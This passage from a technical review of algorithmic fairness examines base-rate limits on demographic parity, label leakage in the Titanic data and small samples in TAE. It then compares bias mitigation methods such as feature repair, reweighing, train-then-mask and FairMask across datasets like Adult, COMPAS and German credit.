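The results on Bank and German credit, the two clearest examples of datasets that can be fitted "fairly and accurately", are hardly better than accepting everyone. The results on Nursery and Ricci are better by 0.26 and 0.18, with ratios near 1, although Nursery has one of the highest-ranked protected attributes. On the *Titanic*, the search gained 0.18 and came close to the 0.8 threshold. Only TAE fits the claim in this comparison, with a result below that of the constant decision.

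### Limits set by the base rates

To reach parity, a forecaster who knows every outcome and may use A loses accuracy equal to the smaller group's share times the gap in base rates. The base rates also limit the F1 that any classifier can reach at a given ratio. The table shows both limits for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Rank of A | Base rates (advantaged, disadvantaged) | Accuracy lost to parity | Highest possible F1 with a ratio of 0.8 |
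|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAE | 1 | 62%, 28% | 6.6 points | 0.92 |
| *Titanic* | 2 | 73%, 19% | 19.1 points | 0.75 |
| Nursery | 3 | 38%, 18% | 6.8 points | 0.94 |
| Ricci | 6 | 60%, 30% | 12.8 points | 0.92 |
| Adult, by sex | 19 | 31%, 11% | 6.4 points | 0.92 |

The loss of accuracy doesn't follow the protected attribute's rank. The attribute ranks first in TAE, third in Nursery and 19th in Adult, yet all three would lose between six and seven points. TAE would lose little despite its wide gap because only 29 of its 151 teaching assistants are native speakers.

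Moving toward parity lowers F1 considerably on the *Titanic* data, in which 339 of the 466 women and 161 of the 843 men survived. To raise the ratio to 0.8, even a perfect forecaster would do best to predict survival for about 330 men who died, which lowers F1 from 1 to 0.75. The automated search reached a ratio of 0.74 with an F1 of 0.73, and the limit at that ratio is 0.77. Averages over several splits can't be compared exactly with a limit for the whole dataset, but the mitigators seem to have done nearly as well as the base rates allow. Feffer and colleagues are therefore right that the *Titanic* is difficult to fit fairly, if fairness means parity. A perfect forecaster would satisfy equal opportunity without any loss of F1.

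### The lifeboat column

The importance ranking for the *Titanic* comes from a model with label leakage, meaning that its features contain the answer. The strongest feature, with 79% of the importance, is a column for lifeboat 13. Lifeboats reveal who survived, and nobody could have known them before the ship sank. The fifth feature, "body", is the number given to a recovered body, so only passengers who died have one. *FairJob* (2024), which introduces a newer dataset for fairness research, lists leakage among the shortcomings of existing datasets.

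One lifeboat held only a few dozen of the 1,309 passengers, so its occupants can hardly account for 79% of the importance. The high figure probably comes from how missing entries were handled. Lale, the open-source library that Feffer and colleagues extended for their study, currently replaces a missing category with the most common one. If it did the same in 2022, and boat 13 was the most common entry, the column mainly marks passengers with no recorded lifeboat, most of whom died.

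Women had priority in the lifeboats, so the lifeboat column is also a proxy for sex, and much of sex's predictive value is attributed to it. The 4% share therefore understates how much sex mattered. Without the lifeboat and body columns, sex would probably rank first, but the base rates would be the same, and so would the accuracy that a perfect forecaster loses by satisfying parity.

### TAE and the size of the sample

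The automated search appears to have learned nothing on TAE. Its average F1 is 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.29 and a ratio of exactly 1. A program that accepted everyone in two of three test sets and no one in the third would have almost the same average and standard deviation.

Other configurations did learn something. The one recommended for F1 in the diagram scored 0.71 with a ratio of 0.51. A rough calculation shows how it could be made fairer. Suppose it gives a top rating to 52 assistants, the number who actually received one. With that ratio, about 16 or 17 of them are native speakers and about 35 are not. Withdrawing the top rating from six native speakers chosen at random raises the ratio to about 0.8. Even if all six deserved it, F1 falls to about 0.63, still well above the 0.51 for "yes to everyone".

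This adjustment requires knowing who is a native speaker, and it does not help non-native speakers. But it suggests that a useful classifier with a ratio of 0.8 exists on the dataset where the protected attribute ranks first. The search could have missed that classifier because it included no method that sets acceptance rates by group.

TAE is also too small for precise measurement. Its 29 native speakers are split across three test sets, with about ten in each, so one decision changes their acceptance rate by about ten percentage points. The ratios of the two configurations that the diagram recommends have standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.23. On Bank, which has 300 times as many rows, the standard deviations are between 0.00 and 0.04. Feffer and colleagues did not record their random seeds, so nobody can reproduce their exact splits.

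### Nursery, Ricci and Adult

Nursery most clearly shows that a high rank doesn't prevent a fair and accurate fit. Its protected attribute ranks third, yet three configurations reached F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.78 with ratios from 0.85 to 1.03.

Fairness is easy here because Nursery contains every possible combination of its eight features exactly once. The features have 3, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 3 possible values, which makes 12,960 combinations. The parents' standing is therefore independent of the other features. It helps predict the outcome, but the other features can't predict it, as with sex and height in the blood bank's records. Any rule that ignores the parents' standing satisfies demographic parity. Nursery disproves the general claim, but real families wouldn't be distributed this way, so it doesn't show what to expect from ordinary data.

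In Ricci, by contrast, the combined exam score has all of the importance, and the other five columns, including race, have none. Race is listed sixth of six, but it is tied with the other four at zero. The conjecture that the strongest features are correlated with the protected attribute must be true here. If one score determines who is promoted, and 60% of white candidates but 30% of the others are promoted, then the score is correlated with race.

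This proxy didn't make fairness infeasible. Ricci's base rates are nearly the same as those of the employer with 1,000 applicants, and a perfect forecaster under parity would have an F1 of 0.88. The automated search reached an F1 of 0.82 with a ratio of 1.06. With 118 rows and a standard deviation of 0.20 in the ratio, this could be partly luck, but it is among the better results in the study.

As with TAE, no result on Adult was both accurate and fair. The automated search reached an F1 of 0.66 but left the ratio almost unchanged at 0.29. The diagram's recommended configurations raised the ratio to 0.81, but F1 fell to 0.09. Accepting everyone would have been better than those configurations on both measures, with an F1 of 0.39 and a ratio of 1.

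The data don't force this choice. If only sex is considered, the base rates allow an F1 of up to 0.92 with a ratio of 0.8, and in 2019 Zhao and Gordon removed most of the gap between men and women on Adult for less than one point of accuracy. The tasks differed, because their network considered only sex, while Feffer and colleagues also required fairness by race. But scoring below a constant decision is a failure of the method. Adult is the largest of the thirteen datasets, so a search limited to 20 hours can make fewer attempts on it.

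The automated search also missed a solution on the speed-dating data. It returned an F1 of 0.44, although a configuration from the grid search scored 1.0 with a ratio of 0.85, above the 0.8 fairness threshold. A perfect prediction of who will like whom suggests another leak, but the solution did exist on the data as given.

### More features or more people

In the 2022 version, Feffer and colleagues suggest that collecting more data to reduce bias may mean gathering more features, not only more examples with the same features. In the 2023 version, they say more firmly that this "should be done by gathering more features". The ranks behind this advice are identical in the two versions, and neither reports an experiment that added features or people to a dataset. A table with more columns may be fairer for other reasons, and the extra columns by themselves also lower the rank of A.

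Part of the advice is correct in theory. The best fair classifier can ignore a new feature, so with enough data, adding one can't make it less accurate. Under parity, the employer with the aptitude test could classify 71% of applicants correctly, while the employer who knew who was qualified could classify 85% correctly. Better information about the outcome made the fair classifier 14 percentage points more accurate, even though it also increased the accuracy lost to parity.

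They add that the new features should not be correlated with the protected attribute. This is hard to combine with the first part when base rates differ, because a feature that predicts the outcome very well must also differ between the groups. In the employer's example, qualification is correlated with sex, so an employer that accepted only features unrelated to sex would have to do without the most useful one. The requirement could also hurt a decision rule that isn't allowed to use A. The employer who saw only qualifications had an error of 45% under parity, and adding a perfect proxy for sex reduced it to 15%.

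The restriction makes more sense for someone who trains an ordinary model without adjusting for fairness. Features unrelated to A then improve predictions without widening the gap by themselves. But checking features one at a time can miss combinations that reveal A.

Other studies attribute bias to the rows of the training data instead. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021) identifies imbalanced examples and improper labels as the main causes of biased training data. Its method addresses both and reportedly makes decisions fairer while improving recall and F1. The paper also cautions that ordinary class-balancing techniques make a model less fair. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Clifton proved that adding synthetic examples from underrepresented groups can reduce bias while keeping prediction errors within a bound, and demonstrated this on five datasets.

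These studies used synthetic examples rather than records of new people, so they don't directly compare collecting more people with collecting more features. They do show that changing the rows can help while the columns stay the same. Whether more people or more features would be more useful probably depends on the dataset. TAE has only 29 native speakers, so it needs more people before anyone can measure fairness on it reliably. Neither more passengers nor more features would narrow the gap in survival on the *Titanic*.

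### The later suite of twenty datasets

In *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification*, the original team (Hirzel and Feffer, 2023) added seven datasets to the thirteen and published code for loading all of them, which makes a broader test possible. They trained XGBoost on each and found that the disparity in its predictions was usually similar to the disparity in the data. That supports using the original ratio as a first indication of how unfair an ordinary model will be. But they didn't rank the protected attributes or apply any mitigators, so the suite doesn't show whether a high rank predicts difficulty.

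A proper test would rank the protected attribute in every dataset, run the same mitigators on each, and compare how far the fair results exceed those of answering "yes to everyone". It would also compare datasets with similar sizes and base rates but different ranks. The seven added datasets help only a little. According to Lale's documentation, their original ratios range from 0.589 for heart disease to 0.957 for credit card defaults, so none is as unequal as TAE or the *Titanic*.

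## How mitigation methods cope with strong proxies

Feffer and colleagues' search failed on TAE and Adult, although a useful fair classifier probably exists for both, so it matters how the mitigation methods work. Some delete or alter the features that reveal the protected attribute. Others change the training to reduce the model's reliance on those features, and a third group adjusts the trained model's decisions. A strong proxy makes some of these methods fail, doesn't affect others, and helps a few.

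### Deleting proxies

Deleting a proxy that has no bearing on the outcome, like hair length in the employer's records, is harmless. But qualification is also a proxy for sex. An employer who deleted it could classify at most 55% of applicants correctly, compared with 85% for one who kept it and used each applicant's sex to reach parity.

Deleting features may also leave much of the disparity. After Feldman and colleagues removed "husband" and many other features from the Adult data, ordinary classifiers still had a disparate impact ratio below 0.8.

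### Repairing features

Feldman and colleagues propose keeping every feature but changing its values so that every group has the same distribution. For each feature, their method ranks the members of each group separately. It then replaces the values at the same rank in the different groups with their median, which for two groups is the midpoint.

In an invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so the repair gives both of them 625. Both groups then average 475. The repair doesn't change anyone's rank within their group or the outcomes.

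A partial repair moves each value only some of the way:

new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

When λ is one half, the woman's score becomes 687.5 and the man's becomes 562.5. A second version instead moves people through the ranking of existing values and gives similar results.

The program needs each new applicant's group as input, because a score of 500 is repaired to a different value for a man than for a woman. With only one feature, accepting everyone with a repaired score of at least 625 is the same as setting thresholds of 750 for women and 500 for men. The method is therefore attribute-aware, even though the classifier never receives A.

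It also repairs features one at a time, so it misses some proxies. For example, the two coin flips reveal a person's group only when compared. Each coin already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing, and the pair still determines A.

Feldman and colleagues measured how the repair affects *utility*, defined as 1 minus the balanced error rate in predicting the outcome. Full repair by sex lowered the utility of a linear classifier on Adult from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Repairing Adult for sex and race together reduced utility about as much as the worse of the two separate repairs.

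The Ricci experiment uses the exam's own pass mark as the correct answer, so utility starts at 100%. After a full repair, both groups pass at the same rate, somewhere between their original rates of 30% and 60%. Given the number of candidates in each group, this implies a utility between about 82% and 88% on the whole dataset. The repair therefore preserves most of the exam score's utility, even though the score is a proxy for race and determines the outcome.

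They suspect that the contrast between Adult and German credit is inherent in the data. Results from another method, described below, make that doubtful.

### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves the features alone and changes how much each past case counts in training. Every combination of group and outcome gets the weight

P(A = a) · P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

In the employer's data, each qualified woman counts 1.5 times and each unqualified woman 0.79 times. The weights are 0.75 for qualified men and 1.38 for unqualified men. In the weighted data, 45% of each group is qualified, so sex no longer predicts qualification.

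Hair length also loses its predictive value, because it was related to qualification only through sex, so using it would not make a model trained on the weighted data more accurate. But qualification remains as informative as before, and an employer who sees it will still accept 300 men and 150 women. Reweighing therefore discourages the use of features that are only proxies, but it does not by itself produce parity.

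Random forest experiments in *FairMask* (Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) fit this reasoning. Reweighing the Adult dataset by sex narrowed the gap in true-positive rates from 24 percentage points to 7, but the gap in positive decisions only from 18 to 15. Accuracy fell from 83% to 75% on Adult, and from 82% to 42% on a dataset of Taiwanese credit card defaults.

Such losses are unusual. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied reweighing to five datasets, including these two, and average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The most likely explanation for the larger losses is a different decision threshold. In the experiment with the 42% result, the classifier found 88% of positives, up from 37%, but only about a quarter of its positive decisions were correct.

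### Training with A and masking it afterwards

Deleting A before training shifts weight onto its proxies, as in the example of the prejudiced loan clerk. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, avoid this with a method called train-then-mask. It first trains a model on all the features, including A, and then gives everyone the same value of A, for example by treating all applicants as women. Finally, it adds a constant to all scores, chosen to make the decisions as accurate as possible on separate data.

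In the loan example, the trained formula is b − x₁ − a, and masking replaces a with a constant, so race no longer affects the rate. The neighborhood never gets a weight.

The theory behind masking assumes that the model ranks any two women in the same order as it would if both were men. Under this assumption, Ghili and colleagues proved that masking produces the most accurate classifier that gives identical scores to people with identical features X and never reverses the order in which the best unrestricted model ranks two members of the same group. The assumption fails if a feature means different things in different groups. Elective computer science courses are an example, because using them to judge applicants underrates those from minority groups.

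They compared the method with deletion and with an older technique that relabels some past cases to equalize the groups' rates. The table lists accuracy and the gap in positive decisions between the groups for linear models.

| | Adult, sex | German credit, age | COMPAS, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 82.5%, 17 points | 75%, 26 points | 76.8%, 35 points |
| A deleted before training | 82.4%, 16 points | 73%, 23 points | 76.5%, 22 points |
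| Train-then-mask | 82.3%, 9 points | 74%, 19 points | 76.6%, 20 points |
| Relabeling | 80.7%, 5 points | 73%, 20 points | 74.7%, 23 points |
| Same decision for everyone | 75.6%, 0 points | 67%, 0 points | 50.9%, 0 points |

On the Adult dataset, masking nearly halved the gap in positive decision rates between the sexes and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while deletion barely changed the gap. The remaining gap of 9 points still corresponds to a ratio of only about 0.5, because few people of either sex received a positive decision. Masking doesn't aim at parity, and features that predict income keep their influence even if they differ between the sexes.

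Ghili and colleagues defend this with the example of a hypothetical college that admits three of four applicants from a protected group and two of four other applicants. The protected applicant it rejects has the same record as an admitted applicant from the other group. A method that equalizes admission rates would make the protected group worse off, even though the college already discriminates against it.

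A further test on the German credit data masked both age and a feature that combines sex with marital status. The model accepted 78% of one age group and 86% of the other, a ratio of 0.91, and was right 71% of the time, which is a utility of roughly 60% on Feldman and colleagues' scale. So a useful classifier that is nearly fair by age exists for these data, and the full repair itself probably caused the fall in utility to 50%.

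### Trees that avoid proxies

A decision tree normally chooses the question that tells it most about the outcome. Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018), in *Fair Forests*, subtract what the answer also reveals about the protected attribute:

fair gain = gain in predicting Y − gain in predicting A

Both gains range from 0 to 1. In the employer's data, qualification has a fair gain of 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90, so the tree will split on it. The salutation has a fair gain of 0.09 − 1.00 = −0.91, so the tree will avoid splitting on it. This method can use a strong proxy if the proxy gives much more information about the outcome than about the group.

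In the published results, a forest of such trees had no gap on German credit (70.0% accuracy), Adult (75.3%) or a large set of health insurance records (84.7%). Raff and colleagues observe that the fairness requirement improved accuracy on two of the datasets.

But the forest almost certainly made the same decision for everyone. Exactly 70% of the German applicants are good risks, and about 75% of the people in Adult have the lower income. The forest also always gave a person the same prediction as their nearest neighbors, as any constant rule would. When the researchers protected each feature of the German data in turn, accuracy was 70.0% every time. The apparent improvement arises because their ordinary forest, at 69.7%, was slightly less accurate than accepting everyone.

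Relationship status remained the most important feature in the fair forest for the Adult dataset, so a feature can evidently rank first in importance without changing anyone's decision.

A well-known method that learns new, supposedly fair features has the same problem as Fair Forests. It gave everyone the same decision on all three datasets that Ghili and colleagues tested.

### Adjusting decisions by group

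Group thresholds correct the acceptance rates without changing the proxies or the model. Strong proxies are therefore no obstacle, provided that the decision-maker knows the protected attribute A and is allowed to use it.

Methods that adjust decisions vary greatly in quality. *Reject option classification* changes only uncertain decisions, in favor of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one. In tests by Peng and colleagues, it cut the gap between the sexes on COMPAS from 14 points to 3 without losing accuracy. On Adult, it left the gap at 18 points and lowered accuracy from 83% to 75%. The ratio of the sexes' positive-decision rates still rose from 0.22 to 0.60, because the method made more positive decisions about both.

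In Smola and Smola's tests on the Adult data, a good mitigator came close to the best achievable result, so the failure doesn't reveal a limit in the data.

### FairMask

FairMask, which Peng and colleagues published in 2021 and revised in 2022, makes direct use of the fact that other features reveal A. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on X and the true value of A.
2. Train a second model to predict A from X, adding synthetic cases so that both groups are equally common.
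3. For each new person, predict A from X.
4. Give the classifier this prediction in place of the true value.

Suppose a woman in the Adult data works long hours. The second model may predict that she is a man, and the classifier then gives her the higher score it would give a man with her record. A woman who works short hours gets no such benefit, and the classifier may now score a man who works short hours as if he were a woman.

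The finished rule depends only on X, so it is attribute-blind. It has the form f(X, g(X)), which Lipton and colleagues used to argue that a rule can be blind in name only. Writing the classifier's score as f(x, a) makes the rule easy to compare with the other methods.

| Method | Score of a person with features x |
|---|---|
| Deleting A before training | P(A = 0 \| x) · f(x, 0) + P(A = 1 \| x) · f(x, 1) |
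| FairMask | f(x, Â), where Â is the predicted group |
| Averaging (Grabowicz and colleagues) | P(A = 0) · f(x, 0) + P(A = 1) · f(x, 1) |
| Train-then-mask | f(x, 0) plus a constant |

The first row assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. Deletion and FairMask both use what x reveals about A, so group membership still affects the decision through proxies, while averaging and masking don't use this information. If X reveals A completely, Â is always correct and FairMask changes nothing.

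Peng and colleagues tested it with random forests on seven datasets, two of which have two protected attributes. They also tried a naive baseline that randomly shuffled the protected attribute. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FairMask | Gap, ordinary | Gap, shuffled A | Gap, FairMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 83% | 83% | 18 | 11 | 10 |
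| Adult, race | 84% | 82% | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| COMPAS, sex | 65% | 65% | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| COMPAS, race | 65% | 64% | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| German credit, sex | 70% | 70% | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Bank, age | 80% | 80% | 26 | 10 | 11 |
| Heart disease, age | 83% | 84% | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| Credit default, sex | 82% | 82% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MEPS medical survey, race | 87% | 87% | 4 | 2 | 3 |

FairMask narrowed most of the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. But shuffling did nearly as well, so most of the improvement comes from withholding the true value of A, not from predicting it. FairMask also didn't bring any dataset across the 0.8 threshold. The four cases that ended with a ratio of at least 0.8 had started at about 0.8 or higher, and the ratio for sex on Adult rose from 0.22 to only 0.54.

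The researchers also emphasize that changing a person's recorded sex or race never changes the decision. That is true of every rule that doesn't use those attributes, including one that rejects everyone who, judging by proxies, seems to be a woman.

FairMask's test on the Adult data was easier than it looks, because the researchers had removed all features without a natural order, including the one that contains the value "husband". When Ghili and colleagues used 13 features of the same data, deleting sex narrowed the gap by less than one point. FairMask might well have achieved as little if the strongest proxies had been kept.

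### Two opposite arguments

Peng and colleagues write that the trade-off between fairness and performance "can be insolvable" when the protected attribute correlates only weakly with the other features. The popular claim, by contrast, is that the difficulty arises when these correlations are strong.

Their argument assumes that A is irrelevant to the outcome in itself and seems informative only because it stands in for other features. Sex may help predict income, for instance, because men in the data work longer hours. If the dataset contains all these informative features, a classifier can use them instead of A. But if A predicts the outcome and is barely related to X, it must carry information that the dataset doesn't otherwise contain, and a classifier that doesn't use A can't recover that information.

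On the opposing view, when A and X are strongly related, nearly every useful feature also contains information about the group. Removing that information would then remove much of what predicts the outcome.

The two arguments assume different definitions of fairness. Under the first, a decision is fair if it doesn't depend on A itself, so it can use hours worked even if men work more hours. The accuracy that could be lost is whatever A adds to X. Under the second, decisions must not differ between the groups, and the designer must achieve this by removing information about A from X. The arguments also differ on whether the useful information is in A alone or in features that overlap with A.

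Without the salutation column, nothing in the records of applicants with certificates reveals their sex, so FairMask can only guess it. The most accurate rule accepts only men with certificates. If FairMask treats everyone as a man, it accepts all certificate holders, which lowers accuracy by 5 points but is the best possible rule under parity. If it treats everyone as a woman, it rejects everyone.

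The trade-off is therefore real, as Peng and colleagues feared, but a useful fair classifier exists. When applications also include the salutation, which reveals sex, FairMask predicts every applicant's sex correctly and again accepts only men. Although the method fails completely, an employer allowed to use sex in its decisions still loses only 5 points under parity.

The difficulties described in both arguments are real, but they come from particular methods rather than from the data. The conjecture about weak correlations is still close to Feffer and colleagues' original remark, because it concerns an attribute with predictive power of its own.

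### An experiment that separates the two quantities

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 neural networks to see when bias mitigation methods fail (*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, 2021). They used images of handwritten digits on a blue or red background. Even digits counted as eligible and odd digits as ineligible, and background color was the protected attribute.

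The color is visible in every image, so A is perfectly predictable. The researchers varied only the color's relation to the outcome in the training data. The test data were always balanced, with half of the even and half of the odd digits on blue. The table compares a plain network with one of the best mitigation methods, LAFTR, which trains a network against a second network trained to recover the protected attribute.

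| Blue backgrounds in training (even, odd digits) | Plain network: accuracy, gap | LAFTR: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 95%, 2 points | 97%, 1 point |
| 10%, 90% | 81%, 35 points | 92%, 14 points |
| 1%, 99% | 56%, 86 points | 67%, 66 points |

In the first row, the protected attribute, color, is perfectly predictable, but this does no harm. A separate classifier could predict color from LAFTR's internal features 99% of the time, although the decisions were almost exactly at parity. Harm appears only when color also predicts the outcome, and it is severe when color and outcome nearly coincide.

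A network that recognized digits and ignored color would be both accurate and fair on balanced test data, so fairness did not require this loss of accuracy. The networks failed because color was the easier clue in training. These figures overstate how well the methods work, because Reddy and colleagues report the best test result for each measure separately, and the best accuracy and the smallest gap may come from different networks.

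The amount of bias also depends on how easily a network can pick up the attribute. In another setting, the protected attribute was the position of a small gray box in the image, which also determines the group with certainty. The box position's correlation with the outcome caused less bias than the same kind of correlation with the background color.

The researchers repeated the test on Adult by changing which ages counted as disadvantaged. When that group made up 6% of the high earners and 36% of the others, the plain network's gap was 22 points, compared with 3 points when the group was equally common in both. One mitigation method, CFair, held the gap to 2 points with an accuracy of 80%, down from 82%. It uses two adversarial networks, one for each outcome, and gives rare combinations more weight. Mitigation can therefore work despite a moderate correlation of this kind.

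A disparity can also arise without either kind of predictiveness. When just 0.1% of both even and odd digits had blue backgrounds, color had no relation to the outcome, but the plain network's gap reached 41 points because its training data included so few blue images.

### Several protected attributes

Making a classifier fairer with respect to one protected attribute, such as sex, can make it less fair with respect to another, such as race or age. Chen and colleagues tested 11 mitigation methods with four types of model on five datasets. When a method targeted one protected attribute, fairness with respect to the other declined in 57.5% of cases overall and in 88.3% of cases for the worst method.

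The harm was smaller where members of one advantaged group were more likely to belong to the other. That makes sense, because if the attributes were identical, correcting for one would correct for both. But the evidence is thin, with only ten pairings and correlations between the attributes from −0.07 to 0.10.

They then had the methods target both attributes and measured the largest difference between any two subgroups, such as white men and non-white women. Reweighing reduced this difference in 90% of the cases, FairMask in 93% and feature repair in 68%. The best method combined a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness, and reduced the difference in 98%. Reject option classification reduced it in only 7%. It has trouble with people who belong to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group, since correcting for sex may change the predictions for a non-white man and a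 white woman in the opposite direction from correcting for race.

Targeting two attributes lowered accuracy by 2.4% on average, only slightly more than the 2.1% for one. But the loss in F1 roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%, which measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods with a deliberately crude baseline that replaces a growing share of the model's decisions with the more common outcome. This always makes the groups more equal, since eventually everyone gets the same decision. The 11 methods beat this baseline in just 52% of cases on average, with a range of 9% to 81%. A poor result from an arbitrarily chosen method is therefore weak evidence that fair classification is hard on that dataset.

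The three best methods performed best on COMPAS. The researchers attribute this to its outcomes being split almost evenly. In each of the other four datasets, one outcome accounts for 76% to 83% of the cases. Five datasets, two of them from the same medical survey, are too few to establish this, but the balance of outcomes is an alternative explanation that doesn't involve A.

### When the attribute has to be inferred

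Many organizations don't record race or sex and can mitigate bias only by guessing them. Strong proxies then help, because they make the guesses more accurate. For example, an employer that doesn't know applicants' sex could treat everyone with long hair as a woman and reject enough qualified people with short hair to equalize acceptance rates between the two hair lengths.

| Share whose hair length matches their sex | Remaining gap between men and women |
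|---|---|
| 50% | 30 points |
| 60% | 27 points |
| 80% | 16 points |
| 90% | 9 points |
| 100% | 0 points |

The gap remains because this employer trusts the guesses. The best blind rule allows for their errors and corrects more strongly.

Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, tested six bias mitigation methods using guessed protected attributes. They simulated guesses of varying accuracy for race in COMPAS and gender in credit card records. For social media data, they used guesses from several existing prediction models. When the guesses were reasonably accurate, the mitigated classifiers were fairer than the best model without mitigation and had similar balanced accuracy. Feldman and colleagues' repair method was the least sensitive to wrong guesses.

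A common tool estimates Americans' race from their surname and address. Wang and Singh note that it performs poorly for people who change their name after an interracial marriage, and they cite a 2019 analysis in which such estimates made decisions look fairer than they were.

Other methods use correlated features directly instead of first predicting the protected attribute. Wang and Singh describe one that applies the fairness requirement to a set of close proxies as if they were the protected attribute, and another that reduces the correlation between the decisions and those proxies. The hair-length table also applies to the first approach, since equal treatment by a weak proxy achieves little.

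Feldman and colleagues point to an older policy that works on the same principle without machine learning. In Texas, the state university admits the top tenth of every high school class. The rule does not use race, but because schools differ in racial composition, ranking students within schools changes the racial composition of those admitted.

### Results by dataset

Studies often use the same dataset differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Some studies of German credit define the groups by age, others by sex. Some studies of Adult leave out "husband". Ghili and colleagues report 77% accuracy for an ordinary model on COMPAS, while Peng and colleagues report 65%, so their features or selection of cases must differ. Newer data help only partly, because few of the mitigation methods described here have results on ACSIncome.

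In the table, losses are in percentage points, and "parity" includes results that only approach it.

| Dataset | Where fairness was cheap | Where it was costly or the method failed | Agreement between studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Parity by sex: most of the gap for 0.9 points of accuracy (Zhao and Gordon); full repair for 2 points of utility (Feldman and colleagues) | Same decision for everyone (Raff and colleagues); F1 of 0.09 under parity by sex and race (Feffer and colleagues) | Good, apart from failures of single methods |
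| COMPAS | Parity by race: gap cut from 28 to 6 points for about 1 point (Jiang and Dobriban) | Four criteria at once: 6 points (Jiang and Dobriban) | Good on small losses, but remaining gaps vary |
| ACSIncome | Parity: gap cut from 25 to 6 points for about 1 point (Jiang and Dobriban) | Four criteria at once: 10 points (Jiang and Dobriban) | Too few comparable studies |
| German credit | Parity by age: ratio of 0.91 with 71% accuracy (Ghili and colleagues) | Full repair by age: no better than guessing (Feldman and colleagues) | Poor; only 1,000 rows |
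| Credit default | Parity by sex: ratio of 1.00 with group thresholds (Lipton and colleagues) | Reweighing: 40 points (Peng and colleagues) | Good, apart from reweighing |
| MEPS | Parity by race: gap cut from 4 to 3 points at no loss (Peng and colleagues) | Ratio of 0.8 or more, but F1 of only 0.30 to 0.38 (Feffer and colleagues) | Unclear; different measures |
| Ricci | Parity by race: F1 of 0.82 (Feffer and colleagues) | Full repair: 12 to 18 points of utility, calculated from the pass rates | Too few studies; 118 rows |
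| *Titanic* | Equal opportunity: no loss for a perfect forecaster | Parity by sex: 19 points for a perfect forecaster | One study of mitigators, but the base rates settle the limit |
| TAE | A ratio of 0.8 with an F1 of about 0.63 seems possible | Automated search: worse than "yes to everyone" (Feffer and colleagues) | One study; 151 rows |
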